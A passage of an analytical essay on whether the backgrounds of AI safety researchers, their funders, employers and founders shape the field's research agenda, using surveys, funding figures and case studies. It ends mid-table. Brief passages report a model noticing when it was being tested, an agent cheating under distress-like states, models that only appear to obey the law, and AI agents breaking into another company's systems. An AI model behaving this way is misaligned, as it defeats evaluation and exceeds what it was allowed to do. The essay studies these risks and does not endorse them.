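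Comparisons by country of residence can also mislead. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 45% of the AI researchers lived in North America but only 15% came from there, while 49% came from Asia. Sorting them by residence would count a Chinese researcher in California as North American. Better comparisons should be possible, because 714 of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents worked in low- and middle-income countries, and the data behind *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* are public.

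### The white male effect

Critics who expect a mostly male field to overlook dangers can point to research on risk perception. *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1994) describes a telephone survey in which about 1,500 Americans rated the health risks of 25 hazards, such as nuclear power, smoking and radon, from 1 (almost none) to 4 (high). White men gave lower ratings than everyone else, which researchers now call the white male effect. White women gave significantly higher ratings than white men for all 25 hazards, while men and women of colour differed on only one, stress.

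This counts against a biological explanation, since a biological difference between men and women should appear in every racial group. Ignorance of science is also a poor explanation, because earlier research found that female physical scientists saw more risk in nuclear technology than their male colleagues did.

Flynn and colleagues found that 246 of the 616 white men accounted for the effect. Without them, white men's average matched everyone else's. (*Gender, race, and perceived risk*, a follow-up, puts the share at 30% of white men.) The 246 were richer, better educated and more conservative than the other respondents, and 63% of them trusted the experts who run nuclear plants, compared with 40% of the others. But the team picked these men for their low risk ratings and compared them mostly with people who saw more risk, so the traits may be typical of anyone who sees little risk, not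 just white men.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Flynn and colleagues suggested that white men see less danger in the world because they control and benefit from so much of it, but their data couldn't test this. In *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) argue that people dismiss a danger when taking it seriously would threaten activities central to their identity. A study of 1,800 people supported their account, in which the effect comes from white men who favour hierarchy and individualism. Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project (2012) adds that men seem more tolerant of risk only when researchers leave out the things that frighten these men. They might have been among the most worried if the hazards had included heavy regulation of business, for instance.

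In AI, the tendency to rate risks as low may also extend beyond white men. *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception*, an earlier draft by Kahan's team, cites a study in which Taiwanese-American men, like white men, rated health and technology risks as low. This is relevant to AI because half of Pew's AI experts were Asian.

Public attitudes to AI show the same gap between men and women. According to *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), gender was the second-best predictor of people's attitudes to chatbots and similar systems, after how much they used them. Men were more enthusiastic and less concerned. Uncertainty may be part of the reason. In a survey of about 3,000 Americans and Canadians, attitudes to risk helped explain why women were more sceptical of AI (Caltech, *New Study Examines Gender Differences in Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence Risk*). Beatrice Magistro, who worked on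 the study, told Northeastern University (2026) that the gap disappeared when women were certain how AI would affect jobs.

The men in AI safety, however, are there largely because they think AI is dangerous. They also differ politically from the men behind the original effect, since only four of the alignment researchers in the AE Studio survey called themselves conservative. The white male effect is therefore a poor reason to think they underestimate AI's dangers in general. Kahan's theory might still apply to particular dangers, though none of these studies tested that. An engineer who is proud of building AI may accept that a badly designed system could cause a catastrophe, but resist the idea that her company's success could give its leaders too much power.

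### What a gap does to the average

Even a real difference between men and women may not change the field's average view much. If the views within each group stay the same:

change in the average = change in women's share × gap between women and men

If women in the field rate a topic's importance half a point higher than men do on a scale of 1 to 5, raising women's share of the field from 10% to 50% would raise the average rating by 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2 points. For example, if men rate the topic 2.5 and women rate it 3.0, the average would rise from 2.55 to 2.75.

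The gaps between men and women in the surveys also imply modest effects. If women had made up half of O'Donovan and colleagues' sample instead of 18%, the share of researchers who worried most about bias would have been 6% instead of about 4.7%. In Pew's survey, the shares of male and female experts who were optimistic differed by 27 points. Even with a gap that large, raising women's share of a field from 10% to 50% would change the share of optimists by only 11 points.

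A small change in the average can matter more when a new line of research depends on a few enthusiasts. Suppose a field has 1,000 members and that their ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point within each group. Only people who rate the topic above 4.5 will drop their current projects to work on it. That is 2.3% of the men and 6.7% of the women:

| Women's share | Average rating | People who start work on the topic |
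|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.55 | 27 |
| 50% | 2.75 | 45 |

The average hardly changes, but about two-thirds more people start work. 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working on power concentration, so 18 more would be a large increase for a topic like that. By the same reasoning, a topic that men like more would lose some of its enthusiasts.

The formula also assumes that members don't influence one another. At the American universities that began to admit women, the existing, mostly male researchers published more on gender afterwards. If something similar happened in AI safety, the average would move by more than the formula predicts.

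### People who never joined

Surveys of a field's members can miss a large effect of background, because people who reject the agenda tend not to join. Suppose that computer science graduates rate the importance of AI takeover at 2.5 out of 5 on average and sociology graduates rate it at 2.0, both with a standard deviation of 1, and that only people who rate it above 3.5 enter the field. About 16% of the computer scientists and 7% of the sociologists would join, with average ratings of about 4.0 and 3.9. The half-point gap among graduates would shrink to less than a tenth of a point among members.

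Discipline affects who joins the field, since computer scientists are more than twice as likely to enter, but a survey of members would suggest that it has almost no effect on priorities. Recruiting more sociologists who already rate takeover above 3.5 would change the field's mix of disciplines but hardly change its priorities. The field would have to admit people who currently see no reason to apply in order to change its priorities.

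Evidence from effective altruism, a major source of recruits, is consistent with this. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, by Pedersen and Moss, analysed answers from about 1,850 people and found that involvement in the movement was the best predictor of priorities. Highly involved people would give 39% of the movement's resources to causes that focus on the long-term future, including global catastrophic risks, compared with 30% among less involved people. Men differed only marginally from others in that choice, though women and non-binary people gave higher priority to climate change and mental health. A few countries with unusual answers drove the differences between Americans and everyone else, so that comparison was not meaningful.

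In the 2022 survey, men, white people and younger people were more likely to put long-term causes first, according to *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*. The link with gender was weaker in the 2024 survey, but the two surveys measured priorities differently, so this doesn't show that men's and women's views have converged. The link between involvement in the movement and concern about AI is also ambiguous, because people may come to care more about AI as they spend time in the movement, or those who disagree may leave.

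Pew's results don't fit the idea that gaps shrink among insiders. The gap in optimism between men and women was 27 points among experts and only 10 among the public (22% of men against 12% of women). This is partly because so few members of the public were optimistic at all. In both groups, men were nearly twice as likely as women to be optimistic. Pew's experts also work on all kinds of AI and didn't have to accept the case for AI safety to be included. To find out how much disagreement is missing from AI safety because people who disagree don't join, researchers would have to survey people who heard that case and chose to work on something else.

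## What newcomers added to the agenda

Surveys of AI safety's members can't show what outsiders would add, but lawyers, voting theorists, philosophers of mind and African researchers have proposed work for the field in recent years. Three questions help to show whether a group introduced a problem or joined existing work on it: whether the group arrived before the topic, whether the topic depended on knowledge that existing members lacked, and whether the field took it up.

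### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the danger that people lose influence over society without any AI system seizing power. It seems like a risk that economists would have introduced. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of the economy and consumer spending about 70%. Companies sell to customers whose wages come from other companies. If AI did most of the work, people would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

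Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing those profits to pay everyone an income would leave citizens dependent on a government that no longer needed them. Aligning each AI system with its user wouldn't be enough either, because every system could follow its instructions while society drifted away from what people want. The researchers propose tracking the drift, for example by measuring AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital.

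Insiders opened this topic themselves, as they did with AI-enabled coups. The paper uses economic reasoning throughout, but none of its six authors lists an economics department. Their affiliations include an alignment group at Charles University in Prague, a British government research agency and machine-learning groups at two universities. One author, David Krueger, had co-written a 2020 research agenda on existential safety. Bostrom had described a slow erosion of humanity's potential as early as 2002. Part of the argument came from the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who warned in 2018 that AI could make basic necessities unaffordable for people, but the team could learn this by reading their work.

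Social scientists came later. The announcement *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* invited economists, political scientists and sociologists to Berkeley in May 2026 for the third meeting in a series. That month, Collins (2026) wrote in *A gradual disempowerment reading list* that he found the topic through an introductory course and chose it because it suited his background.

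The newcomers have found gaps in the argument. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios use sociology, economics and history only superficially. Each change makes the next one worse, and hardly anyone fights back. People also react to what they expect, as when a false rumour of bankruptcy starts a run that ruins a sound bank. Fear of advanced AI could therefore cause upheaval before the AI exists. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest, but mainly to explain how AI could suppress it. Jedlička's objection is strongest for the early years, when strikes and elections would still work.

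*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds an economic explanation for why companies might leave AI's work unchecked. The cost of automating work falls quickly, while the cost of checking it stays high because checking takes human time. Suppose an AI system writes a report for $1 and an expert charges $30 to find any errors. One report in 100 contains an error that does $5,000 of damage, and the company pays a fifth of that. An unchecked report costs the company $11 on average and a checked one costs $31, so the company saves money by skipping the check. But the unchecked report costs society as a whole $51 on average, because other people bear the rest of the damage.

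### Lawyers and liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants to adapt an old legal remedy to AI: making companies pay for all the damage they cause. His summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, identifies two weaknesses in current law: victims must prove negligence, and courts can seldom award punitive damages. Nobody could collect compensation after a disaster large enough to bankrupt the company or kill the claimants, so when a smaller accident occurs, Weil would let courts also charge the company for the catastrophe it risked.

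For example, suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, which is an expected loss of $100 million. If the same release has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a smaller accident that victims can sue over, a court would have to add $1 billion to the damages for that accident to make the company face the disaster's full expected loss.

The proposal gives technical researchers the new question of how much preventing a given small failure also reduces the chance of a catastrophe. Without an answer, a company might train away only the fault a test exposed and leave its cause in place.

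Weil was new to AI safety research but not to the community. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an episode of Filan's podcast AXRP, he says he had loose ties to rationalists and effective altruists for years and had known about AI risk for over a decade. He had thought of it as a technical problem. In 2023 he joined PIBBSS, a summer fellowship mostly for people from other disciplines, where he was the only lawyer among 15 to 20 fellows. His idea drew on environmental law, in which a carbon tax makes polluters pay for harm to others. The idea clearly depended on his legal knowledge, though he had heard the field's arguments long before he contributed.

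### AI that follows the law

Other lawyers want AI systems themselves to obey the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical president who secretly orders military AI agents to kill a senator. The agents hack his campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A human soldier would have had a duty to refuse, and O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require the same of AI agents.

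The argument draws on their legal training. A victim can often sue a private company, but legal immunity often protects officials and the state. The threat of punishment is therefore weakest in government, where AI agents could do the most damage, so designing agents to refuse illegal orders matters most there.

The basic idea is much older. In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson describes a workshop after the Singularity Summit at which two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. Hanson thought law mattered more. He argued that someone choosing a country to retire to would worry less about the inhabitants' values than about whether they would respect her property. In the blog post *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, one reader writes that she first thought the proposal unlikely to work against machines far more powerful than people, then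 partly changed her mind.

Cullen O'Keefe, then at OpenAI, proposed law-following AI in a series of posts, *Law-Following AI* (2022). The first four posts scored between 2 and 11 votes on the AI Alignment Forum. One commenter on *Law-Following AI 1* imagined a machine building warp drives while following modern building codes to the letter. O'Keefe replied that someone would choose which laws the system had to follow, and that the law already has ways to settle disputes about its meaning.

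Interest grew later, and more than forty scholars met in Cambridge in August 2025, according to *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026). *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, January 2026) still found that alignment research had "generally overlooked" law. It suggests using legal methods as well as legal rules. For instance, judges' techniques for reading ambiguous statutes could help a model apply a vague principle written by its developer.

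Lawyers can't make the proposal work without the field's older research into deception. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) warns that unless researchers can detect strategic misalignment, developers may reward systems for merely appearing to follow the law.

### Votes, and cooperation between AI systems

Social choice theorists study how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that AI developers face the same problem when raters disagree. An example with five raters and three possible answers shows what the theory can add:

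| Number of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |

A majority prefers A to either alternative. But if every rater compares every pair, the usual reward model gives the highest score to the answer with the most total wins. A wins 6 comparisons, B wins 7 and C wins 2, so the chatbot learns to favour B. If the developer had left out C, which nobody ranked first, A would have won by three votes to two.

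B may still be a sensible choice, since nobody ranked it last. Social choice theory can't settle that, but it shows developers that they have chosen a voting rule, and which one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys later work, including proofs that some alignment methods violate properties people want in a fair procedure.

This case does well on all three tests, though many of the researchers involved already belonged to the wider AI community. They combine social choice with computer science, and had held a workshop every two years since 2006. They knew about social choice before AI safety needed it, and alignment researchers have started to use their work.

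Game theorists are harder to credit with adding a new problem. The problem in their case is that two AI agents could each serve their owners faithfully and still wreck a deal by both threatening to walk away. Kolt and colleagues mention Dafoe and colleagues' proposals from 2020 and 2021 to use game theory and research on conflict. But the agenda Krueger co-wrote in 2020 also called for research on the side effects of many AI systems interacting, so insiders had noticed the problem by then.

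### Philosophers of mind

AI welfare research asks whether AI systems have interests of their own and could therefore be harmed or benefited. AI safety had philosophers from the start, but research on AI welfare needed specialists in consciousness. By 2024, David Chalmers, Jonathan Birch, Eric Schwitzgebel and others had treated AI welfare as a near-term issue. That November, *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) urged AI companies to acknowledge the issue, start assessing their systems for relevant features, and prepare policies. It observes that for most of the previous decade, companies had appeared to treat AI welfare as an imaginary or far-future issue.

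Some companies now take the question seriously, but safety researchers have been slower to adopt it. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) notes that people generally still class it as ethics. Protecting a model's welfare can also conflict with safety work, because many safety tests deceive a model about its situation, which might wrong a model that had interests. The paper sets consciousness aside and argues that if a model has internal states that work like distress, they will affect its behaviour whether or not it feels anything. A coding agent in such a state might, for example, be quicker to cheat on a task it kept failing. Safety researchers would then have a reason to measure these states even if they thought machines could never suffer.

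### Chinese research groups

Chinese groups have mostly joined existing lines of research. *The State of AI Safety in China* identified 11 groups behind much of the country's work on advanced AI by May 2024. Their topics included making models forget dangerous knowledge and testing them for power-seeking, both of which Western researchers were already studying. Chinese institutions launched a national AI safety association at the French AI Action Summit in early 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluations of advanced models built on global best practices.

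A possible exception is the safety of AI services that imitate people, which a Chinese standards committee listed among its 2026 priorities, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. But American and British researchers were also studying what happens when people trust chatbots too much, so the topic didn't depend on Chinese expertise. China's main contribution so far seems to be more researchers working on shared problems. The evidence could understate China's originality, though, because Concordia AI's figures cover research on "frontier AI safety" and will tend to miss problems outside that category.

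### An African agenda

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) is the best example of newcomers proposing something the field has largely ignored. The 25 researchers and practitioners drew on African cases, such as an attempt to influence Ghana's presidential election with comments written by ChatGPT. They also analysed national AI strategies and found that only 26.8% of the countries measured had taken any concrete action on safety, accuracy or reliability. They called for an African AI safety institute, tests in more than 25 African languages, and a yearly forum under the African Union.

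Many of the risks newcomers describe, including deepfakes and surveillance, were already familiar elsewhere. Their most distinctive concern is dependence on American and Chinese companies for models and data centres. If a health ministry runs its clinics on a foreign company's AI model, the company or its government could cut off access during a dispute, even if the model is perfectly aligned. A researcher in San Francisco has little reason to think of this risk, because the servers are in her own country.

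Segun and colleagues say that African perspectives have not meaningfully entered global debates on AI safety. Some of the language work has made progress, since Kenya took part in the international testing exercise. Dependence on foreign suppliers has had less attention, and it is not among the dangers that AI companies' safety policies generally cover. Safety researchers could reply that it belongs to trade or industrial policy. That division is reasonable only if people in those fields study how a sudden loss of AI would affect a hospital. The proposal is also recent, and law-following AI took three years to get from forum posts to a large workshop.

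Newcomers can also study the field itself, as Silva and Oduro did when they counted safety papers with support from a Black in AI Safety and Ethics fellowship.

### Whether better AI opened the topics

Advances in AI explain the timing of several of these topics better than recruitment does. O'Keefe and colleagues say that earlier legal scholars expected programmers to translate laws into computer code one by one. Models that could read statutes made this unnecessary. According to O'Keefe and colleagues' report on the Cambridge workshop, GPT-3.5 earned a B at best on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades three years later. Hanson had argued for law-abiding robots long before these models existed, but his proposal was hard to act on when no machine could read a statute. Voting theorists likewise had little to offer until companies began training models on human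 feedback.

The first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, also led several governments to set up AI safety institutes, and Chinese institutions used the French summit as an occasion to launch their association.

Better AI doesn't determine what people do with it. The newcomers' knowledge mattered more to the quality of the work than to when it began. By February 2025, before the law review article appeared, OpenAI's published rules already required its models to comply with applicable laws. (O'Keefe's earlier posts may have influenced this, but there is no direct evidence.) The lawyers explained why this principle matters most in government and raised harder questions, such as which country's law an agent should follow. Similarly, human feedback created the problem of combining votes, but the theorists already had proofs about voting rules that machine-learning researchers might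 have taken years to rediscover.

### New disciplines and new groups of people

Most of these contributions came from new disciplines rather than new demographic groups. Of the 17 people who wrote the survey of legal alignment, 16 list an institution in North America or Europe. They brought different training to a field that was already concentrated in those regions. The African agenda is the only case here in which region clearly affected the choice of problem, and it also shows the least sign of uptake. One case isn't enough to tell whether researchers are slower to take up ideas from people in new places than from people in new disciplines.

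The two kinds of variety can also work together. Kolt and colleagues think law has an advantage over company-written principles because democracies make laws through legitimate, accountable institutions. Segun and colleagues report that activists in Uganda worry about police use of facial recognition, given the government's record on human rights. A Ugandan lawyer working on legal alignment might start by asking what an AI agent should do when the law orders it to identify protesters. An American lawyer could ask the same question but would be less likely to have clients who needed the answer.

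## Separating membership from money, employers and founders

The influence of donors and employers on AI safety research is hard to separate from that of the researchers, because donors and employers also choose who joins the field. The lawyers and philosophers who brought new topics to AI safety needed grants, jobs and readers, as did everyone already in the field. The organisations that supply these may therefore set the agenda, and it may make little difference who the researchers are.

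### How the causes connect

The founders attracted the first recruits, persuaded the first donors and gave the field much of its vocabulary. Donors and employers now influence who joins by paying for fellowships and jobs, and they also influence what members study. Members influence donors in turn, because some people who recommend grants come from the same community.

Suppose an AI company and a non-profit each employ 100 safety researchers. The company employs 90 men and the non-profit 50. At the company, 80% of both men and women study misalignment, compared with 20% of both at the non-profit:

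| | Men who study misalignment | Women who study misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 72 of 90 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Non-profit | 10 of 50 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Both together | 82 of 140 (59%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |

Overall, men look twice as likely as women to study misalignment, but there is no difference within either organisation. If the company's managers choose everyone's topic and hired mostly men for unrelated reasons, the gap is due to confounding, meaning a third factor (here the employer) affects both gender balance and topic. In that case, the company could replace half its men with women without changing its agenda.

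But perhaps the women cared more about social harms and chose the non-profit so that they could study them. Gender then does affect what people study, and the employer is a mediator, a step between the cause and its effect. Someone who compared only colleagues would find no gap and wrongly conclude that gender made no difference. Accounting for employers can therefore remove a false effect of membership or hide a real one, and the numbers are identical in both cases.

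Selection can also create a pattern that didn't exist before people joined. Suppose 50 of a fellowship's 100 applicants are strong programmers, and half of the programmers and half of the others are very worried about AI takeover. The fellowship admits everyone who is a strong programmer or very worried. It takes all 50 programmers, of whom 25 are very worried, and 25 other people, all very worried. In a survey of the fellows, programmers would seem less worried than the others, although programming skill and worry were unrelated among the applicants.

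### One dominant donor

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gives far more to AI safety than any other private donor. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts its AI safety grants at $409 million in 2025, about 72% of the $566 million listed for that year. The true figure may be higher, because Coefficient's public grants database leaves out some large grants. The bulletin's forecast for 2026 is $1 billion from Coefficient out of about $1.85 billion, or 54%. These shares are rough, since some money appears twice, Coefficient's 2026 figure covers catastrophic risks in general, and the list leaves out government funding and companies' spending on their own research.

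The money is also less varied than the falling share makes it look. Coefficient's main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Moskovitz is also providing $29 million of the $63 million in grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large donor, recommended in its main 2026 round.

*A genealogy of AI safety*, a database of events in the field up to June 2026, concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. It lists about $340 million from government bodies over several years, but its annual totals for Coefficient stop at 2024. Coefficient gave more than that government total in 2025 alone.

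Of the $764 million in individual grants in the database from all sources, $326 million went to building the field, through fellowships, regranting funds and large government programmes. Another $97 million went to evaluations, which test what AI systems can do. Interpretability received only about $1 million, yet the number of papers on it rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. A further $84 million in grants isn't assigned to any topic in the database, and some of that probably paid for interpretability too. Even so, grants for interpretability are unlikely to explain its popularity.

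Donors influence the agenda more directly when they restrict what applicants can propose. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, was open to applicants from any country, but only for work on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The funder's *Project Tailwind*, launched in September, invites people to found new AI safety organisations, and according to Manifund it automatically rejects ideas unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. People from different countries and professions can apply, but none of them could use the money to study discrimination in hiring.

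AE Studio's 2024 research suggests that these priorities reflect donors' views more than the wider movement's. Alongside its survey of alignment researchers, the company asked about 250 effective altruists to rate how promising various causes were and to guess how the community would rate them. Respondents guessed that AI risk and existential risk would rank highest, averaging 4.43 out of 5, but the actual average was 3.84. They gave their own highest ratings to global health, animal welfare and research on how to give effectively. The causes that received the most money matched their guesses better than their own ratings. AE Studio thinks the biggest donors care more about existential risk than most of the movement does, and that members infer the community's views from where the money goes.

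However, the survey excluded people who worked on technical alignment, so it left out many of those most likely to rate AI highly. Including them would probably have narrowed the gap. Still, a few donors can evidently fund priorities that many members don't share, so changing the movement's membership might do little unless it also changed who decides on grants.

### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

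If money could easily redirect researchers, their backgrounds would matter less. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how biomedical scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered grants for particular topics. Even a small change of topic took a substantial amount of money. In the abstract of an earlier draft, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers estimated that a change of one standard deviation, which he called "a qualitatively small difference", took four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract omits that figure, so it is only a rough guide.

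Scientists cared much more about whether a topic resembled their past work than about how much money was offered. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that having past work in the top 1% for similarity to the topic had roughly 100 times as much effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th percentile.

At $1 million each, redirecting 50 researchers would cost $50 million a year. Coefficient could afford that, and the cost may be lower in AI safety, where many projects need no laboratory. But it would usually be cheaper to recruit students who haven't yet specialised, or people whose work is already close to the topic. Donors' large spending on building the field fits this strategy. Money therefore probably has much of its effect on AI safety's agenda by changing who joins the field, so it matters whom donors choose to recruit.

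Things other than money can also change what a scientist studies. At American universities that began admitting women, professors who already worked there published more on gender without special grants for it.

### What companies make possible

AI companies influence research partly by controlling access to their models. According to Transformer, a university lab could train a language model with a few computer chips less than ten years ago. The most advanced models now cost far more than any university lab can afford. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method for translating a model's internal activity into readable text. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, the company used it to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found that the model recognised it was being tested in 16 to 26% of benchmark transcripts, but in under 1% of real use. An outsider could not have made that comparison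 without access to the model's internals and customers' conversations.

Researchers outside AI companies can study the models and tools that companies release. In 2024 Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a free set of tools for looking inside its open models. Interpretability may have spread partly because companies made it easier for students to start. Interpretability receives very little grant money, which fits this explanation better than one based on donors. The explanation also doesn't depend on researchers' gender or nationality.

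Industry accounts for 26% of the events that the database records for 2024 to mid-2026, compared with 29% for researchers and 24% for governments. These shares don't measure how much research each group does, because an event can be anything from a publication to the founding of an organisation, and the person who built the database covered recent years in more detail. Anthropic is connected to more of these events than any other organisation.

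Employers can also end a line of work. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power over four years to its Superalignment team, which studied how to supervise systems more capable than people. It disbanded the team in May 2024. This research lost its main backer even though the field had much the same members as before. Researchers later pursued some of the team's goals through other projects.

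Employers are harder to blame for the neglect of topics that need no access to advanced models. A political scientist doesn't need such access to study how a company's chief executive might use AI to seize power. If companies had been the main obstacle, independent researchers should have taken up the subject early, but few did before 2025. Independent groups also do work that could embarrass companies. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate. One was Redwood Research, a non-profit that Coefficient funds (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*).

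Donors and employers are becoming harder to tell apart. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, up from nothing in 2025. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares, and its seven co-founders plan to give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American giving, but only if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public.

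Researchers who hope for this money might avoid topics that would lower the value of those shares, even if no donor asked them to. Some donors are trying to limit their financial ties to AI companies. Coefficient gives away its stakes in the AI companies it invests in, and the Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their staff. Researchers' own backgrounds do little to protect them from this financial pressure, since someone from any country may need a grant.

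### What conferences reward

Most academic AI researchers need papers at major conferences to get jobs. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* argues that the usual rewards for novelty and fast publication favour improving average results over studying rare disasters. A researcher can write a clear paper about a new method that raises a safety score from 90% to 95%, but might spend months checking whether another team's method fails once in 10,000 attempts and find only that it doesn't.

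In the paper's pilot study of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent check of its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. With so few papers and one person coding them, the true share with an independent check could be as high as 28%. A shortage of independent checks would fit the argument about incentives, but the cost of repeating experiments or a lack of access to the models could also explain it.

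When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included preprints and other papers from safety labs, the research was still mostly technical. If conferences were the main reason for the field's technical focus, we would expect researchers to write about different things elsewhere. The finding therefore suggests that researchers' training and employers matter at least as much as reviewers do, though the evidence is limited because many preprints later become conference papers.

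### How long founders' influence lasts

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes how founders' ideas can outlast their direct involvement. It argues that people interested in effective altruism, the far future and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They maintain it through web forums, careers advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions.

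The paper imagines a computer science student who wants to know whether the technology she is learning to build is ethical. She joins a student group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows online debates about humanity's future, and takes a job building language models. She spends her evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. By the time she chooses a research problem, the community has influenced her reading, her career and her idea of a good research question. Fellowships can also introduce her to mentors and colleagues from the same community.

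Ahmed told a workshop at Stanford that a shared outlook had also made the community very good at building the field and spreading information, according to *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, from Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society. The workshop report adds that the same outlook risks shutting outsiders out. At the same event, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued for wider participation using one of the field's own arguments. A system that pursues an imperfect measure of what people want can do great harm to whatever the measure leaves out, and people the designers never consulted are likely to notice omissions.

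AI safety research has moved away from its founders' methods more than from their concerns. In *A genealogy of AI safety*, philosophy, strategy and abstract theories of agents make up 67% of events from 2005 to 2013 but only 6% from 2024 onwards. The early figure is based on only nine events, but the database also records that in 2024 Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute closed and the institute Yudkowsky founded moved from technical research to communications and policy. Experiments on language models replaced the founders' theories, but many of these experiments test for deception and hidden goals, which were among the dangers Yudkowsky had warned about.

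The best measurements of how leaders affect a field come from biology. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. They compared 3,076 small research areas where these scientists had worked with about 31,000 similar areas whose leading scientist was still alive. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the area, and everyone else published 8.6% more.

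Collaborators had written about 11% of the papers. By these estimates, an area that would otherwise have produced 100 papers would have about 9 from collaborators instead of 11, and 97 from other people instead of 89. The newcomers mostly came from other fields, drew on different literature and were unusually likely to write highly cited papers.

Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge the stars, rather than because the stars controlled grants or journals. But fewer newcomers seemed to arrive where the stars' surviving collaborators formed a close-knit group or could limit access to money and publication.

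AI safety is also close-knit, and some early members now advise on grants. Yudkowsky is one of 15 evaluators for Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaking platform that expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, and founding a field differs from leading one small part of it. But their study shows that a field's direction can change when outsiders feel free to enter, even if nobody had formally barred them. The change was gradual and modest, so the founders' influence on AI safety could persist for years after their theories go out of fashion.

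### Comparisons that would separate the causes

Researchers could compare different applicants to the same donor. Coefficient, for example, could check whether people from different countries and disciplines proposed different topics for a single call, including in the proposals it rejected. Outsiders can't do this because its public database lists only the grants it made. The call would also have to let applicants choose their topic, since a call limited to catastrophic risks would hide some of the differences.

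Studying the same researchers before and after they change funder or employer could help separate the influence of money and employers from that of who the researchers are. The FTX Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, gave at least $18.7 million to AI safety in 2022 before his company collapsed that November. Someone could check whether its grantees' research topics changed more after the collapse than those of similar researchers with other donors. If the grantees moved towards their new donors' priorities, money would be the likely cause. The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team allows a similar study. Much of the data is already public, but a study limited to people who stayed in the field would miss those who left because they refused to change topic.

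Fellowships could provide something close to an experiment. Applicants just above the admission cutoff should closely resemble those just below it, so later differences in their research would mostly be due to the fellowship. MATS already scores its applicants. But if 30% of the people just below the cutoff later studied misalignment and 40% of those just above it did, a study would need about 360 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With around 120 fellows in a cohort, that would take many cohorts.

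That comparison would show how a fellowship changes its fellows, but not how new members change the field. To study how they change the field, a fellowship could randomly choose which mentors receive a fellow from another discipline or region, then track what the mentors publish. A change in the mentors' own topics would be strong evidence that membership affects which topics get studied.

Comparing countries is easier but less reliable. Chinese researchers have different employers and donors from American ones, yet study many of the same technical problems. This is evidence against both Western membership and Coefficient's money as the main reason these problems get studied, but Chinese researchers follow Western work closely and could have taken up the problems from it. The comparison may also become harder to interpret because the Astralis Foundation now funds AI safety in Asia, including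 China.

### Which explanation fits each skew

Until someone runs such tests, the existing evidence supports different explanations for different complaints about the agenda:

| Alleged skew | Best explanation | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
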